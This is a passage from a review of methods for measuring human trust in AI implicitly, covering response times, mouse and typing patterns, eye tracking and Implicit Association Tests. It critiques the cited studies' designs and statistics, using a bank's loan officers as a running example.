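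The last experiment changed the payoffs. In groups of four, 175 people decided how many of 40 points to put into a shared pot. For every point contributed, each member received 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 points. An influential earlier study by Rand, Greene and Nowak used the middle value and found that people who decided faster contributed more.

| Return to each member per point | Average contribution | Faster half of participants | Slower half of participants |
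|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% |

Fast decisions were more generous than slow ones when giving was cheap and less generous when it was expensive. At the middle cost, the difference was not significant. People chose quickly when they picked the option that most of them found attractive.

If a bank's AI assistant is usually right, most of its recommendations will be easy to accept, so officers will accept them quickly and override them slowly. If it is usually wrong, they will override quickly. A bank that compared the two response times and concluded that its officers trust the assistant "automatically" might only have measured how good the assistant is. It would first need to estimate how clear each case is, for example from the decisions of officers who don't have the assistant.

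Evans, Dillon and Rand (2015) also argued, based on seven studies in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*, that people are slow when they feel torn between helping themselves and helping others. Very selfish and very generous decisions were both faster than decisions in between. Making people feel more conflicted slowed them down and produced more intermediate decisions. Encouraging people to rely on intuition made them more cooperative but did not change how conflicted they felt, which suggests that conflict and reflection are separate.

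If this pattern holds for advice, an officer who ignores the assistant's risk estimate and one who adopts it completely may both be quick, while one who moves partway toward it is slow. Latency would then rise and later fall as influence increases. A researcher who tested only for a linear relation might find a correlation near zero and wrongly conclude that latency and influence are unrelated.

### What latency can reveal

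Latency can still be useful. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) replied that Krajbich and colleagues had refuted only the practice of labeling an answer intuitive because it was fast. They defended experiments in which researchers create a conflict themselves and measure how much it slows people.

In one reasoning problem, Paul belongs to a group made up almost entirely of nurses, but his description sounds like a doctor's. Most people go by the description. In an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic, people who went by the description in such problems still took about 5 seconds longer than when the description and the group suggested the same answer. The delay suggested that they had detected the contradiction, even though their answers gave no sign that they had considered the makeup of the group.

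The bank could use a similar design, showing officers pairs of equally difficult applications with equally long recommendations. In each pair, one recommendation would contradict the documents. If officers accept both recommendations but take longer over the contradictory one, the contradiction has probably affected them even though their choices don't show it. The delay alone would not establish that the effect was unconscious.

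Pennycook and colleagues accept that accumulation models can also explain why conflict slows people. They disagree with Krajbich and colleagues about what happens during the extra time. Both groups expect people to take longer when two options compete, and the bank's design depends only on that slowdown.

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, used response time to rank people who had made the same choice. In their first experiment, 61 people each made 30 choices, starting with one between a certain $0 and an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50. Among the 44 who declined this gamble, those who took longer tended to be less averse to losses, as measured by all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). The slower people had probably come closer to accepting the gamble.

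Slow choices were also less stable. In another experiment, people faced the same gambles twice. The choices they later reversed had taken a median of 2.36 seconds the first time, compared with 1.40 seconds for the ones they repeated. The relation held after the researchers controlled for how close the two options were in estimated value.

Konovalov and Krajbich estimated people's preferences from response times alone. Estimates from a drift diffusion model correlated at 0.36 to 0.57 with estimates based on choices. A simpler method, which used only the slowest 10% of each person's decisions and assumed the person was nearly indifferent in those, gave higher correlations of 0.44 to 0.71. The longest pauses can therefore be the most informative, which is a reason not to delete them too freely.

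The method requires suitable data. When the researchers fitted the model to each person separately, they had to exclude 16 of 39 people in one data set because the estimates were unusable. They could also calculate the preferences at which a person would be indifferent because they knew the exact amounts of money on offer, but there is no formula for calculating this for a loan application.

The finding about reversals is the most useful one for the bank. The bank could show officers some of their accepted applications again after a few weeks and check whether they reverse the slow acceptances more often than the quick ones. If they do, a long pause would help identify decisions worth reviewing. The pause would not show whether the officer doubted the assistant or the applicant. The bank would also miss officers who are immediately convinced by a wrong recommendation, and they may be the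 ones it most needs to find.

### Choosing between an AI and a person

In *A race to belief*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) applied the drift diffusion model directly to trust in AI. They gave 102 Colombian university students 30 short scenarios in which someone needed guidance. Some called for factual knowledge and others concerned personal relationships. Students moved a slider between 0 (complete preference for an AI such as ChatGPT) and 100 (complete preference for a person).

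In the model, evidence drifted toward the AI in factual scenarios (average drift rate −1.26) and toward the person in social ones (0.70). The starting point was close to midway between the two in both types of scenario. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas conclude that the students had little initial bias and that their preferences formed as they considered each scenario.

To check the model, the researchers correlated each student's confidence with the drift rates across the 30 scenarios. The correlations averaged 0.736 and were positive for 91 of the 93 students they could include. They take this as confirmation that drift rate is a valid index of trust from moment to moment.

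The drift rate and the confidence score are not independent, however, because both depend on the same slider. The side a student picked gave the choice, which the researchers used to estimate the drift rate. The slider's position gave the confidence score, from −1 (complete preference for the AI) to 1 (complete preference for the person). Choosing the AI therefore made a student's confidence score negative by definition and also pulled the scenario's drift rate in the negative direction.

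The drift rates in this correlation were also averages for each scenario, so every student's answers were compared with the same 30 numbers. A high correlation shows that a student preferred the AI in roughly the same scenarios as the other students did. Suppose half of the scenarios were factual, with one drift rate for all factual scenarios and another for all social ones. A student who always moved the slider the same distance from the middle, and sided with the majority in 26 of the 30 scenarios, would have a correlation of 0.73, even though her answers contained no information about degrees of confidence and her response times did not contribute to the result.

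A better test would ask for confidence separately and leave out the direction of the choice. Researchers could then check whether the size of a student's own drift rate predicts how sure she is better than her choices alone do.

The latencies are also a problem because they include time spent reading the scenario and dragging the slider. Drift rate and boundary separation could vary between students and between scenarios, but the model used a single non-decision time of about 2.4 seconds. If one scenario was longer or one student read slowly, the extra time would appear in the estimates as weaker evidence or greater caution. The AI was also always on the left, so the design can't separate a preference for AI from a tendency to move the slider left.

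The students' choices in the experiment are still good evidence that they preferred AI for facts and people for personal matters. Because the scenarios were hypothetical and no one received any advice, these choices concern whom the students would consult and provide little evidence of how much an AI's answer would influence them.

### A latency without a result

Some studies record latency without reporting the results. In *When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026), 120 people completed 12 tasks with neutral or manipulative AI responses. The manipulative ones appealed to authority, urgency, popular opinion or the common good. The researchers recorded latency as one of their behavioral outcomes and clearly defined it as the time from the appearance of the AI's response to the final decision.

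The study reports no average latency for any condition and does not test whether manipulation changed latency, so it provides no evidence on whether manipulated people hesitate more or less. In its main result, a "behavioral vulnerability index" averaged 0.58 with appeals to authority and 0.22 with neutral responses. The index combines compliance, trust and emotional reactivity, but not latency. A separate model of how participants influenced one another includes a latency measure, but the paper does not show what that measure contributed.

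Asif and colleagues also report their main result inconsistently, giving the correlation between manipulation intensity and the index as 0.71 in one place and 0.90 in another. Manipulation intensity would account for about 50% of the variation in the index at the first value and 81% at the second. One figure might come from individual responses and the other from averages, which usually correlate more strongly, but the paper does not explain the difference.

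### Mouse movements and typing pauses

Mouse movements can provide more detail than response time alone. If an officer starts moving the cursor toward "override" and then curves back to "accept", the cursor's path suggests that both options attracted her. Researchers usually measure how far the cursor strays from a straight line from its starting position to the chosen button.

Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, tested whether the path of a person's mouse relates to their trust in an AI. Their 146 participants judged whether tweets were offensive while an AI suggested an answer, and some features of the mouse path were related to how much participants said they trusted the AI. This supports using mouse movements as a convenient substitute for a trust rating, but it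 does not show that they reveal trust people fail to report.

Wohlschlegel, Jaki and colleagues, in *I Drift Away Therefore I Am In Decisional Conflict*, compared advice from people and algorithms. When participants relied on human advice, their mouse paths strayed more and their responses came later. Reliance on algorithmic advice showed the opposite pattern. The researchers suggest that people revise their beliefs more extensively when they take advice from another person. If so, a slow, wandering response indicates greater influence, although researchers in many advice studies would score the slowness as distrust. Mouse paths alone can't distinguish influence from distrust, so researchers would also need to measure how much people's answers changed.

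In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) analyzed 1,447 recorded sessions in which people wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3. After accepting a suggestion, writers paused for a median of 2.8 seconds, about 19 times the usual interval between their keystrokes. This pause came after the decision, so it can't be hesitation about whether to accept.

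The results also depend on what counts as a pause. Davalos and Zhang divided typing into bursts wherever a writer stopped for at least 2 seconds, a conventional cutoff, and compared the length of the writers' bursts with the length of the AI's insertions. The AI's insertions were longer by 1.13 standard deviations of the paired differences with this cutoff, by 3.73 with a cutoff of half a second, and by 0.52 with a cutoff of 3 seconds.

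A classifier based on timing almost perfectly identified one extreme form of reliance, in which a writer pasted in nearly the whole text and then lightly edited it. The researchers had simulated those sessions, so the result does not show how well the classifier would work on real ones. It was much worse at distinguishing ordinary use of the AI from writing with little or no AI help.

About 93% of the AI-inserted characters survived in the final texts, which could mean either that writers accepted suggestions uncritically or that they chose good ones. The keystroke log also can't show whether a writer spent those 2.8 seconds rereading the suggestion or planning her next sentence, but an eye tracker could at least show which part of the screen she was looking at.

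## Gaze and visual attention

An eye tracker can show what the loan officer was looking at during her six-second pause. She was probably checking something if she was looking at the applicant's income statement, but she may only have been reading the recommendation if her eyes were on that. Researchers have tried for at least a decade to estimate trust from such differences, mostly in people supervising a self-driving car or another automated system.

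### What an eye tracker records

Most eye trackers film the eyes, and software calculates where they are pointing many times a second. Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, fitted drivers in a simulator with glasses that took a reading every 20 milliseconds. When successive readings stay close to one spot, the software counts them as a fixation. Researchers then mark out areas of interest, such as the recommendation and the income statement, and calculate several measures for each:

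| Measure | What it is | What can change it besides trust |
|---|---|---|
| Dwell time | Total time spent looking at an area, often as a share of viewing time | Longer or harder text |
| Fixation count | Number of separate fixations in the area | More words to read |
| Revisits | Returns to the area after looking elsewhere | Losing one's place, or having time left over |
| Time to first fixation | Time until the eyes first reach the area | A flashing alert, or an area close to where the person was already looking |
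| Pupil size | Diameter of the pupil | A darker screen, or a harder case |

Researchers can measure readers' gaze on single words. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025), which covers people reading answers from language models, lists the length of the first fixation on a word, the time before the eyes move on to the right, and the total time on the word.

Researchers choose the borders of the areas. Cai and colleagues first drew ten areas, then merged the four on the windshield into one and the four on the car's tablet into another. This gave them more data per area, but they could no longer tell which part of the tablet a driver had looked at.

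Where people look depends heavily on what they are doing. In a study by Cai and colleagues, 34 drivers had to look at a tablet to hand control to the car, because the tablet held the button for doing so. The study's estimates imply that the share of time drivers spent looking at the tablet was about five times as large during the handover as it was once the car was driving, though one sentence in the paper states the reverse.

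In the same model, the area looked at, the driving mode and the passage of time accounted for 82% of the variation in dwell time, and stable differences between drivers accounted for only 1.8%. Drivers could still have differed in where they looked, because dwell time here is a share of viewing time. A driver who looks more at the tablet has to look less at something else, and a single term for each driver can't capture that. Researchers who want to compare people's trust should use gaze on the same area in the same situation, and check that the measure is repeatable there.

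### The monitoring hypothesis

Most attempts to infer trust from gaze depend on the monitoring hypothesis, which holds that people check a system less as they trust it more. The reasoning is that checking the system takes visual attention away from other tasks. A driver who is watching a video has to look away from it to check the road, and she will do that more often if she expects the car to make mistakes.

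Inferring trust from gaze makes sense when people can check the system by looking at a particular place that they would otherwise ignore, and when they have something else to look at. Without the video, a driver might watch the road because there is nothing better to look at, even if she trusts the car completely. She also has to be free to choose where she looks. Instructions to supervise the car could explain her gaze, just as they could explain the drivers' hand positions in the study by Petkac and colleagues.

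Suppose an AI assistant at a bank sorts incoming applications in one window while an officer writes letters in another. The officer checks the sorting ten times an hour in her first week and twice an hour in her fourth. Rising trust would explain the change, but so would a heavier workload or her having learned which hours bring the difficult applications.

### Evidence from people supervising automation

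*Keep Your Scanners Peeled* (Hergeth et al., 2016) tested whether people monitor automation less when they trust it more. In a driving simulator, 35 people worked on a task that required them to look away from the road while the car drove itself. Those who reported more trust in the automation tended to monitor it less often, and people also monitored it less as their trust rose during the session. The second finding is more useful because it concerns changes within the same person, which a generally cautious personality can't explain, although practice might.

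Walker, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gaze behaviour and electrodermal activity*, added electrodermal activity, a measure of sweating. Drivers with higher trust ratings watched the road less, paid more attention to a second task and had lower electrodermal activity. The first two results are nearly the same, since drivers who look away from the road mostly look at the second task. Gaze and electrodermal activity together predicted trust ratings better than either did alone. Adding a second predictor nearly always improves the fit to the data at hand, so the convincing test is whether the combined measure also predicts trust ratings better for new drivers.

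In *Gaze behavior, skin conductance, and trust in automation*, a master's thesis that appears to come from the same project, Wang (2018) put one group in a simulated car that drove perfectly and another in a car that drove poorly. The first group reported more trust, and people with more trust monitored less. This design makes the link between trust and gaze hard to interpret, because a car that drives poorly also gives people more to look at. The driving could have changed both gaze and trust without either affecting the other. Giving everyone the same drive, but telling them different things about the car's record beforehand, would avoid this problem.

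*A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention Allocation* (Sato, Inman and colleagues, 2023) combined three experiments in which people monitored an automated system. It used Lee and See's distinction between trust based on how well a system performs, how it works (process) and what its designers meant it to do (purpose). People who trusted the system's performance more looked at it less. Sato and colleagues found no such relation for process or purpose.

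That pattern is plausible because watching a system reveals its mistakes but little about its designers' intentions. Still, only a direct comparison could show that gaze relates differently to the three kinds of trust. If it does, a general trust questionnaire covering all three would correlate with gaze less strongly than one covering only performance.

A larger experiment followed the same measures over time. In *Automation to Autonomy*, Sato, Chancey and Yamani (2025) had 75 people track a target and monitor a system at the same time, with help from a signaling aid that was right 70% of the time. Over three sessions, people looked at the monitoring task less and their trust in the aid's performance rose, but their trust based on process and purpose didn't. The result fits the hypothesis, but boredom, skill and almost anything else that changes with practice would also correlate with trust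 in this design. The evidence would be stronger if the people whose trust rose most also had the largest drop in looking at the monitoring task.

All of these studies checked gaze against trust ratings, so they support using gaze only as a continuous substitute for ratings when a person supervises a machine while doing other tasks.

### What an even split means

In 2025, Lee and Gutzwiller reviewed 22 articles on trust and gaze. About half reported a significant negative relation between trust and monitoring, and about half found no significant relation.

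Small samples could produce an even split, so the split doesn't show that the hypothesis is true half of the time or that the two halves cancel out. The table shows what to expect if all 22 articles had tested the same true correlation with 35 people each, the sample size Hergeth and colleagues had.

| True correlation between trust and monitoring | Expected significant negative results out of 22 | Average correlation in those significant results |
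|---|---|---|
| 0 | fewer than 1 | −0.39 |
| −0.20 | about 5 | −0.42 |
| −0.33 | about 11 | −0.45 |
| −0.50 | about 19 | −0.52 |

If the true correlation were a moderate −0.33 in every study, sampling error alone could produce the even split between significant and nonsignificant results. Chance is a poor explanation for the significant half if trust and monitoring are unrelated, because researchers would then have to run about 440 such studies to get 11 significant negative results.

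A weak relation combined with publication bias is harder to rule out. With a true correlation of −0.20, 53 studies would yield about 11 significant results and 42 nonsignificant ones. If researchers published only a quarter of the nonsignificant studies, a reviewer would find the same even split. Researchers can also test several gaze measures against several trust scales and emphasize the pair that correlated significantly, which would add significant results.

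The last column of the table shows why the significant studies can't settle the question. With 35 people, a correlation has to reach about −0.33 to be significant, so studies that pass this threshold report correlations of around −0.4 or −0.5 almost regardless of the true value. Significant correlations are exaggerated more in smaller samples, and some studies have far fewer than 35 people. In *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) trained a gaze-based classifier of trust on data from ten people.

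A count also gives a study of ten people the same weight as a study of 100. Pooling the correlations, as Sato and colleagues did for three experiments, would estimate the size of the relation and show whether it varies between studies more than expected by chance.

### Which looks count as monitoring

The relation between gaze and trust probably varies, because the studies differ in ways that should affect it. They differ in whether people have a competing task, whether the questions are about a system's performance or trust in general, and whether they compare different people or follow the same person as her trust changes.

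Findings also differ on how gaze relates to trust. In *Investigating Shifts in Driver Attention and Trust Across Manual and Autonomous Driving*, Cai, Demir and colleagues (2025) reported that drivers with higher trust looked at the displays inside the car more often and for longer, the opposite of what a simple version of the monitoring hypothesis predicts. The 34 participants were apparently the same drivers as in the 2026 paper.

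The team had expected trusting drivers to look more at the tablet, which the team grouped with secondary tasks. But these drivers had no secondary task, and the tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming roadwork and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so a driver might have looked at it to monitor the car. A researcher who classed the tablet as part of the automation would score the same glances as distrust.

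In *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024) predicted the opposite of the monitoring hypothesis. They analyzed 22 people who directed simulated drones to search for tornado survivors while the quality of the system's suggested flight paths switched between good and poor every three minutes. They expected people with high trust to look longer at the important parts of the interface, and people with low trust to look around restlessly for reassurance. This prediction is as reasonable as the monitoring hypothesis, so researchers need to choose between the two before they see the data.

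Gibbs and colleagues also left out six people whose trust ratings varied too little to sort into high and low. This makes sense for building a model, but it removes the cases where an implicit measure would be most valuable, because these people's trust may have changed even though their ratings barely did.

A third kind of study treats looking itself as reliance. In *Humans vs. Robots*, a human or robotic hand pointed to the place where an object was about to appear. The study counted more time spent looking at that place before the object appeared as more reliance on the cue.

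### Gaze follows events, trust lingers

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports a driving experiment that measured gaze and trust often enough to compare how they change. The 40 participants were allowed to watch YouTube videos while a simulated car drove itself, but they were responsible for safety. The first drive was sunny and uneventful. The second had heavy rain and poor visibility, and the car drifted toward the lane marking four times. The researchers told participants that half their pay depended on how well the second drive went, though everyone later received the full amount.

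Average trust, which participants rated aloud eight times per drive, fell from 5.72 to 3.77 on a 7-point scale. The share of time they spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%, and the number of times they took over the steering rose from 1.3 to 3.3 per drive. All three changes are in the direction the monitoring hypothesis predicts, but rain and a drifting car are good reasons to watch the road at any level of trust.

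The ratings changed by about 1.8 standard deviations and gaze by about 0.7, so a single spoken question was more sensitive than an eye tracker in this experiment. The comparison is rough because the two measures have different sources of noise and only 33 of the drivers had eye-tracking data.

On a third drive, the car twice swerved hard into the neighboring lane. Half of the drivers experienced this early in the drive, which left time to observe the recovery. Their trust dropped after the first swerve, started to rise within 10 seconds of the end of the second, and continued to rise over later ratings. Monitoring jumped when the car failed, then fell back with no further trend. Ebinger and colleagues caution that their data can't establish whether trust and monitoring recover at different speeds.

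If drivers' gaze returns to normal before their reported trust does, gaze reflects mainly what the car is doing now, while trust also reflects what it did a few minutes ago. Eye tracking would then suggest that trust had recovered while drivers still had doubts, which only the questionnaire would detect.

### When reading the answer is the task

Chat lacks both conditions that make the monitoring hypothesis plausible. A loan officer can't use the assistant's recommendation without reading it, and she usually has nothing else to watch while she reads. Both trust and distrust can produce long or short dwell times. An officer who distrusts the assistant might read its answer twice to find the mistake, or skip it. One who trusts the assistant might study the answer because she thinks it is worth studying, or glance at the last line and click "accept".

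Gaze on an AI's answer also depends on the answer's length and layout. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), people read language model answers either one at a time or side by side in pairs. They paid more attention to the beginning of an answer than to the rest, and they spent more of their time on the early part when the answer was longer. People reading a single answer tended to finish early and go back to parts they had already seen. A researcher who counted those revisits as a sign of distrust would measure more distrust in the single-answer layout, even if people trusted the answers equally in both.

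Other researchers interpret revisits as a sign that the reader needs help. *From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) describes an AI assistant that uses a summary of a person's eye movements to infer what they need. In one example, the reader of a text about quantum physics returned several times to the terms "theorem" and "correlated" and reread the opening. She was probably having trouble with the physics, but someone who doubted the author could show the same pattern.

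Trust may not predict even deliberate checking of a chatbot's answers. In a survey of chatbot users, *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found a correlation of 0.01 between self-reported trust in the chatbot and self-reported verification of its answers. The 95% interval ran from −0.15 to 0.17, which excludes a moderate correlation but not a weak one. The survey measured trust and verification with one question each, and people may misjudge how often they check. Still, if some users verify out of habit, and others trust a chatbot because they have verified its answers before, then checking would be a poor measure of trust even if it were recorded perfectly.

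In experiments, gaze can change when trust does. In the laboratory part of *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information*, 40 people read health information written by professionals or a language model, with source labels that were sometimes false. Trust ratings, fixations, eye movements and pupil size varied with both the real source and the label. The effect of the source is harder to interpret because texts from different sources also differ in wording and difficulty, whereas researchers can put either label on the same text.

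### Attention without eye movements

People can also attend to something without looking at it, as drivers do when they notice a cyclist from the corner of an eye. Psychologists call this covert attention, and an eye tracker can't record it. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, tested whether people covertly attend to an AI's mistakes. They use "healthy distrust" to mean a careful stance toward a system, short of rejecting it. This stance might include a vague sense that something is wrong, which people may find hard to express in a rating.

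One method uses a temporal-order judgment. Two shapes appear on opposite sides of a screen, each flickers briefly, and the participant says which flickered first. When the flickers are only a few milliseconds apart, participants make mistakes. These mistakes show how their attention was divided, because people register a change sooner in something they are attending to.

The researchers analyzed the answers with the Theory of Visual Attention, which treats perception as a race. Each flicker takes a random amount of time to register, and the shape that gets more attention tends to finish sooner. Two numbers describe the race. Attentional capacity (C) is how many such events a person can process per second. Attentional weight (w) is the share of that capacity that one of the shapes receives. If that shape flickers t seconds before the other, then

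chance of saying it flickered first = 1 − (1 − w) × e^(−C × w × t)

Suppose C is 100 per second and attention is evenly divided (w = 0.5). When the flickers are simultaneous, people choose each shape as "first" half the time. When one leads by 20 milliseconds, they choose it 82% of the time. If that shape's weight is 0.6 instead, they choose it 60% of the time when the flickers are simultaneous and 88% when it leads. Changing the weight therefore shifts answers toward one shape, whereas changing the capacity, C, affects how accurate people are about both.

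In the first experiment, 32 students learned rules for sorting line drawings into two types. The rules were easier to apply to blue drawings than to red ones. Peters and colleagues expected the harder drawings to attract more attention, but a red drawing shown beside a blue one had an attentional weight of only 0.45.

The second experiment, with 51 students, added a mock AI. A letter in the middle of the screen showed how the AI had classified both drawings, and the classification could be right for both, one, or neither. Participants knew that no real AI was involved, and the researchers asked them to imagine one. After each judgment about the flickers, they had three seconds per drawing to say whether the classification was correct.

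If errors attract attention, a wrongly classified drawing should have a weight above 0.5 when it appears beside a correctly classified one. Its weight was 0.50, with a 95% interval from 0.49 to 0.51. This narrow interval allows for only a tiny average shift toward the error.

Capacity was 112 events per second when both classifications were right and 106 when both were wrong. The interval for the difference, from −2.1 to 14, just includes zero, and the researchers call the evidence "anecdotal". The difference is also small in practice, since with evenly divided attention and a 20-millisecond lead, it would lower the rate of correct answers from about 84% to 83%. Participants whose capacity fell more were no better or worse at judging the classifications (r = 0.04), so the drop did not seem to reflect useful vigilance.

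Attentional weight again followed difficulty, with easier drawings receiving slightly more attention, but even this may be an effect of color. The blue lines contrasted more strongly with the gray background than the red ones, which could have made them easier to notice. In the first experiment, when both drawings were red and one was harder to sort, the harder one had a weight of 0.51, so difficulty without a color difference had no clear effect. Peters and colleagues doubt that color explains everything, because the lines were thin, but they suggest swapping the colors to test this.

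The researchers conclude that the measure has limited use as an indicator of healthy distrust, and the experiment supports that for this kind of task. It did not test whether covert attention follows trust, because the researchers collected trust and distrust ratings six times but left them out of the analysis. Participants may also have had little to trust or distrust, since the AI was imaginary. The flicker came almost two seconds after the drawings appeared, by which time some people may have noticed an error and shifted their attention elsewhere.

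### Measuring checking instead of trust

Gaze supports safer inferences about checking than about trust. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang et al., 2026) examines whether people who have seen an AI's output go back to the chest X-ray itself, and whether explanations that are easy to compare with the image make this more likely. *An Eye Tracking Study* (Allawati, McKay et al., 2026) examines whether people who use a search engine scroll past its AI-generated answer to the ordinary links below.

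In both cases, the AI's output and the evidence are in different places, so people have to look from one to the other. The bank could arrange its screen the same way, with the recommendation on the left and the applicant's documents on the right. Suppose the assistant misreports an applicant's income and an officer accepts its recommendation. If she never looked at the income statement, she almost certainly did not check the figure. If she did look, she may have missed the error, or noticed it and decided it didn't matter.

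Eye tracking shows the bank which decisions went through unchecked, but not why. The officer might trust the assistant, be in a hurry, or have seen the income figure the day before. Accepting the assistant's advice without checking it also doesn't prove that the advice influenced her decision. If each document opens in a separate window, the log file already shows whether she opened the income statement, and the tracker adds only whether she looked at the figure once it was open.

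## Association tests of attitudes toward AI

The pauses and glances discussed so far come from people using an AI. In the Implicit Association Test (IAT), people instead sort pictures and words as fast as they can, and researchers infer from their speed whether they associate AI with good or bad things. Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz introduced the test in 1998, and it became best known for measuring racial attitudes. Other researchers have since adapted it to robots, automation and AI, often hoping to find attitudes that people can't or won't report.

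### How the test works

In one of the largest such studies, Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, had people sort ten images and ten words with two keys. Five images showed AI doing a job, such as a driverless car, and five showed people doing the same jobs. Half of the words were positive, such as "joyful", and half were negative, such as "nasty". One version of the test ran like this:

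| Block | What people sorted | Left key | Right key | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Images | Humans | AI | 20 |
| 2 | Words | Good | Bad | 20 |
| 3 and 4 | Both | Humans or good | AI or bad | 20 and 40 |
| 5 | Words | Bad | Good | 20 |
| 6 and 7 | Both | Humans or bad | AI or good | 20 and 40 |

The test assumes that people sort faster when things they already associate share a key. Someone who thinks better of humans than of AI should therefore be faster in block 4 than in block 7. Practice on the first pairing can slow people down on the second, so other versions reversed the order.

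Researchers turn the difference in speed into a D score:

D = (mean time when AI shares a key with "good" − mean time when AI shares a key with "bad") ÷ standard deviation of the times in both blocks

If a loan officer takes an average of 900 milliseconds to respond when AI shares a key with "good" and 750 when it shares a key with "bad", and the standard deviation is 300, her D score is 150 ÷ 300 = 0.5. A positive score here means she favors humans. Dividing by the standard deviation makes slow and fast people easier to compare, because slow people tend to have larger differences in milliseconds.

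Fietta and colleagues counted scores above 0.2 as a negative attitude toward AI, scores below −0.2 as a positive one, and scores in between as neutral. For the loan officer, a score of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of 60 milliseconds. These cut-offs are conventions, and nothing in the study suggests that people just above 0.2 treat AI differently from people just below it.

A single score is also too noisy for such fine distinctions. With 40 trials per block, the D score of someone with no preference has a standard error of about 0.22. About 37% of people without a preference would therefore score outside the neutral range by chance, half of them on each side.

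### An apparent dissociation in 829 people

Fietta and colleagues recruited people online around New Year 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, and analyzed data from 829 of them. By the association test's cut-offs, 77% were implicitly negative toward AI and 6% were positive. But when asked for their opinion of AI on a 5-point scale, about 70% chose one of the two positive answers. The test and the question put 87% of participants in different categories. Fietta and colleagues call this a dissociation and suggest that attitudes toward technology suffer from "unconscious and innate biases".

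The paper's counts and percentages are enough to reconstruct the whole pattern:

| Stated opinion of AI | IAT negative | IAT neutral | IAT positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 439 | 107 | 38 | 584 |
| Neutral | 158 | 26 | 10 | 194 |
| Negative | 42 | 6 | 3 | 51 |
| Total | 639 | 139 | 51 | 829 |

The 87% figure provides almost no evidence about how people's IAT scores relate to their opinions, because the totals alone produce the mismatch. Most people are above the midpoint on the question and above the cut-off on the test. With the same totals, about 87% of people would fall into different categories on the two measures if the measures were completely unrelated, and 88% would if both ranked all 829 people in exactly the same order. The table does show a weak relation in the expected direction. The IAT classed 75% of people with a positive opinion as negative toward AI, compared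 with 82% of everyone else.

A hidden dislike of AI is only one possible explanation for the gap between the two averages. Another is that the question is about AI alone, while the IAT compares AI with humans. Someone who would rate AI 4 out of 5 and people 5 could answer the question positively and get a D score of 0.5 without contradiction.

The images may also have biased scores in favor of humans. Every AI image showed a machine doing a person's job, and one showed a war drone, paired with a soldier. A participant who likes her phone's translation app may well dislike war drones. The psychologists Klaus Rothermund and Dirk Wentura have argued that people simplify an IAT by using one key for whatever stands out. Negative words tend to stand out, and unfamiliar images, such as a drone delivering pizza, might too.

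Fietta and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They note that they used only images of AI replacing people, that some of the human images showed strongly gendered roles, such as a male soldier, and that the question did not closely match the test. They suggest asking people how good it is to use AI instead of humans to deliver packages or drive a car. If people answered positively and still had high D scores, the case for a dissociation would be much stronger.

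People who worked in AI were less negative than other people on both the IAT and the question, however, which suggests that the IAT scores were not pure noise. Occupation accounted for slightly more of the variation in D scores (3.2%) than in stated opinion (1.9%). A valid measure of attitudes toward AI should show a difference between these groups, but people who work in the field are also more used to seeing pictures of AI, which may have affected their IAT scores.

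### Choosing between two robots

*Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) illustrates a different mismatch between test and questionnaire. It used an IAT to compare two Army robots, a tracked vehicle and Spot, a four-legged robot that looks like a dog. The 113 undergraduates responded in 877 milliseconds on average when Spot shared a key with positive words, and in 939 milliseconds when the tracked vehicle did. The 95% interval for the average D score ran from 0.07 to 0.25, so the preference for Spot was probably real, but it was small enough that Fietta and colleagues' cut-offs would class the average student as neutral.

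The students' D scores did not correlate significantly with either of two questionnaires about robots (r = 0.05 and −0.09). The study presents this as evidence that implicit tests reveal attitudes that self-reports miss. But the questionnaires measured attitudes toward robots in general, with items such as whether a person would feel uneasy in a job that involved using them. A student who loves all robots equally should show a positive attitude on such a questionnaire and score zero on the IAT. A more direct comparison would be to ask the students which of the two robots they liked better, and they might have openly preferred the one that looks like a dog.

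Findings on robots vary. In a 2023 study by Lee and Yen, an IAT comparing human and robot service workers correlated with self-reported attitudes and intentions. Koch (2017), in *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction*, found a weak negative relation among 53 people. In a sample that small, a correlation of −0.10 would have a 95% interval from about −0.36 to 0.18, so the true relation could be weakly positive. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* notes that the field has no recognized implicit measure, which makes it hard to tell whether results differ because people's attitudes differ or only because the tests do.

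### From liking AI to trusting a system

None of these tests measures trust as Lee and See define it. "Good" and "bad" are evaluations, and a person can find a war drone horrible and still expect it to work. Researchers could bring the test closer to trust by changing the words. For example, *Science-utility and science-trust associations and how they relate to knowledge* uses an IAT that contrasts science with opinion and has participants sort words into "trustworthy" and "untrustworthy". But that test concerns science as a whole, and an AI version would likewise concern AI as a whole.

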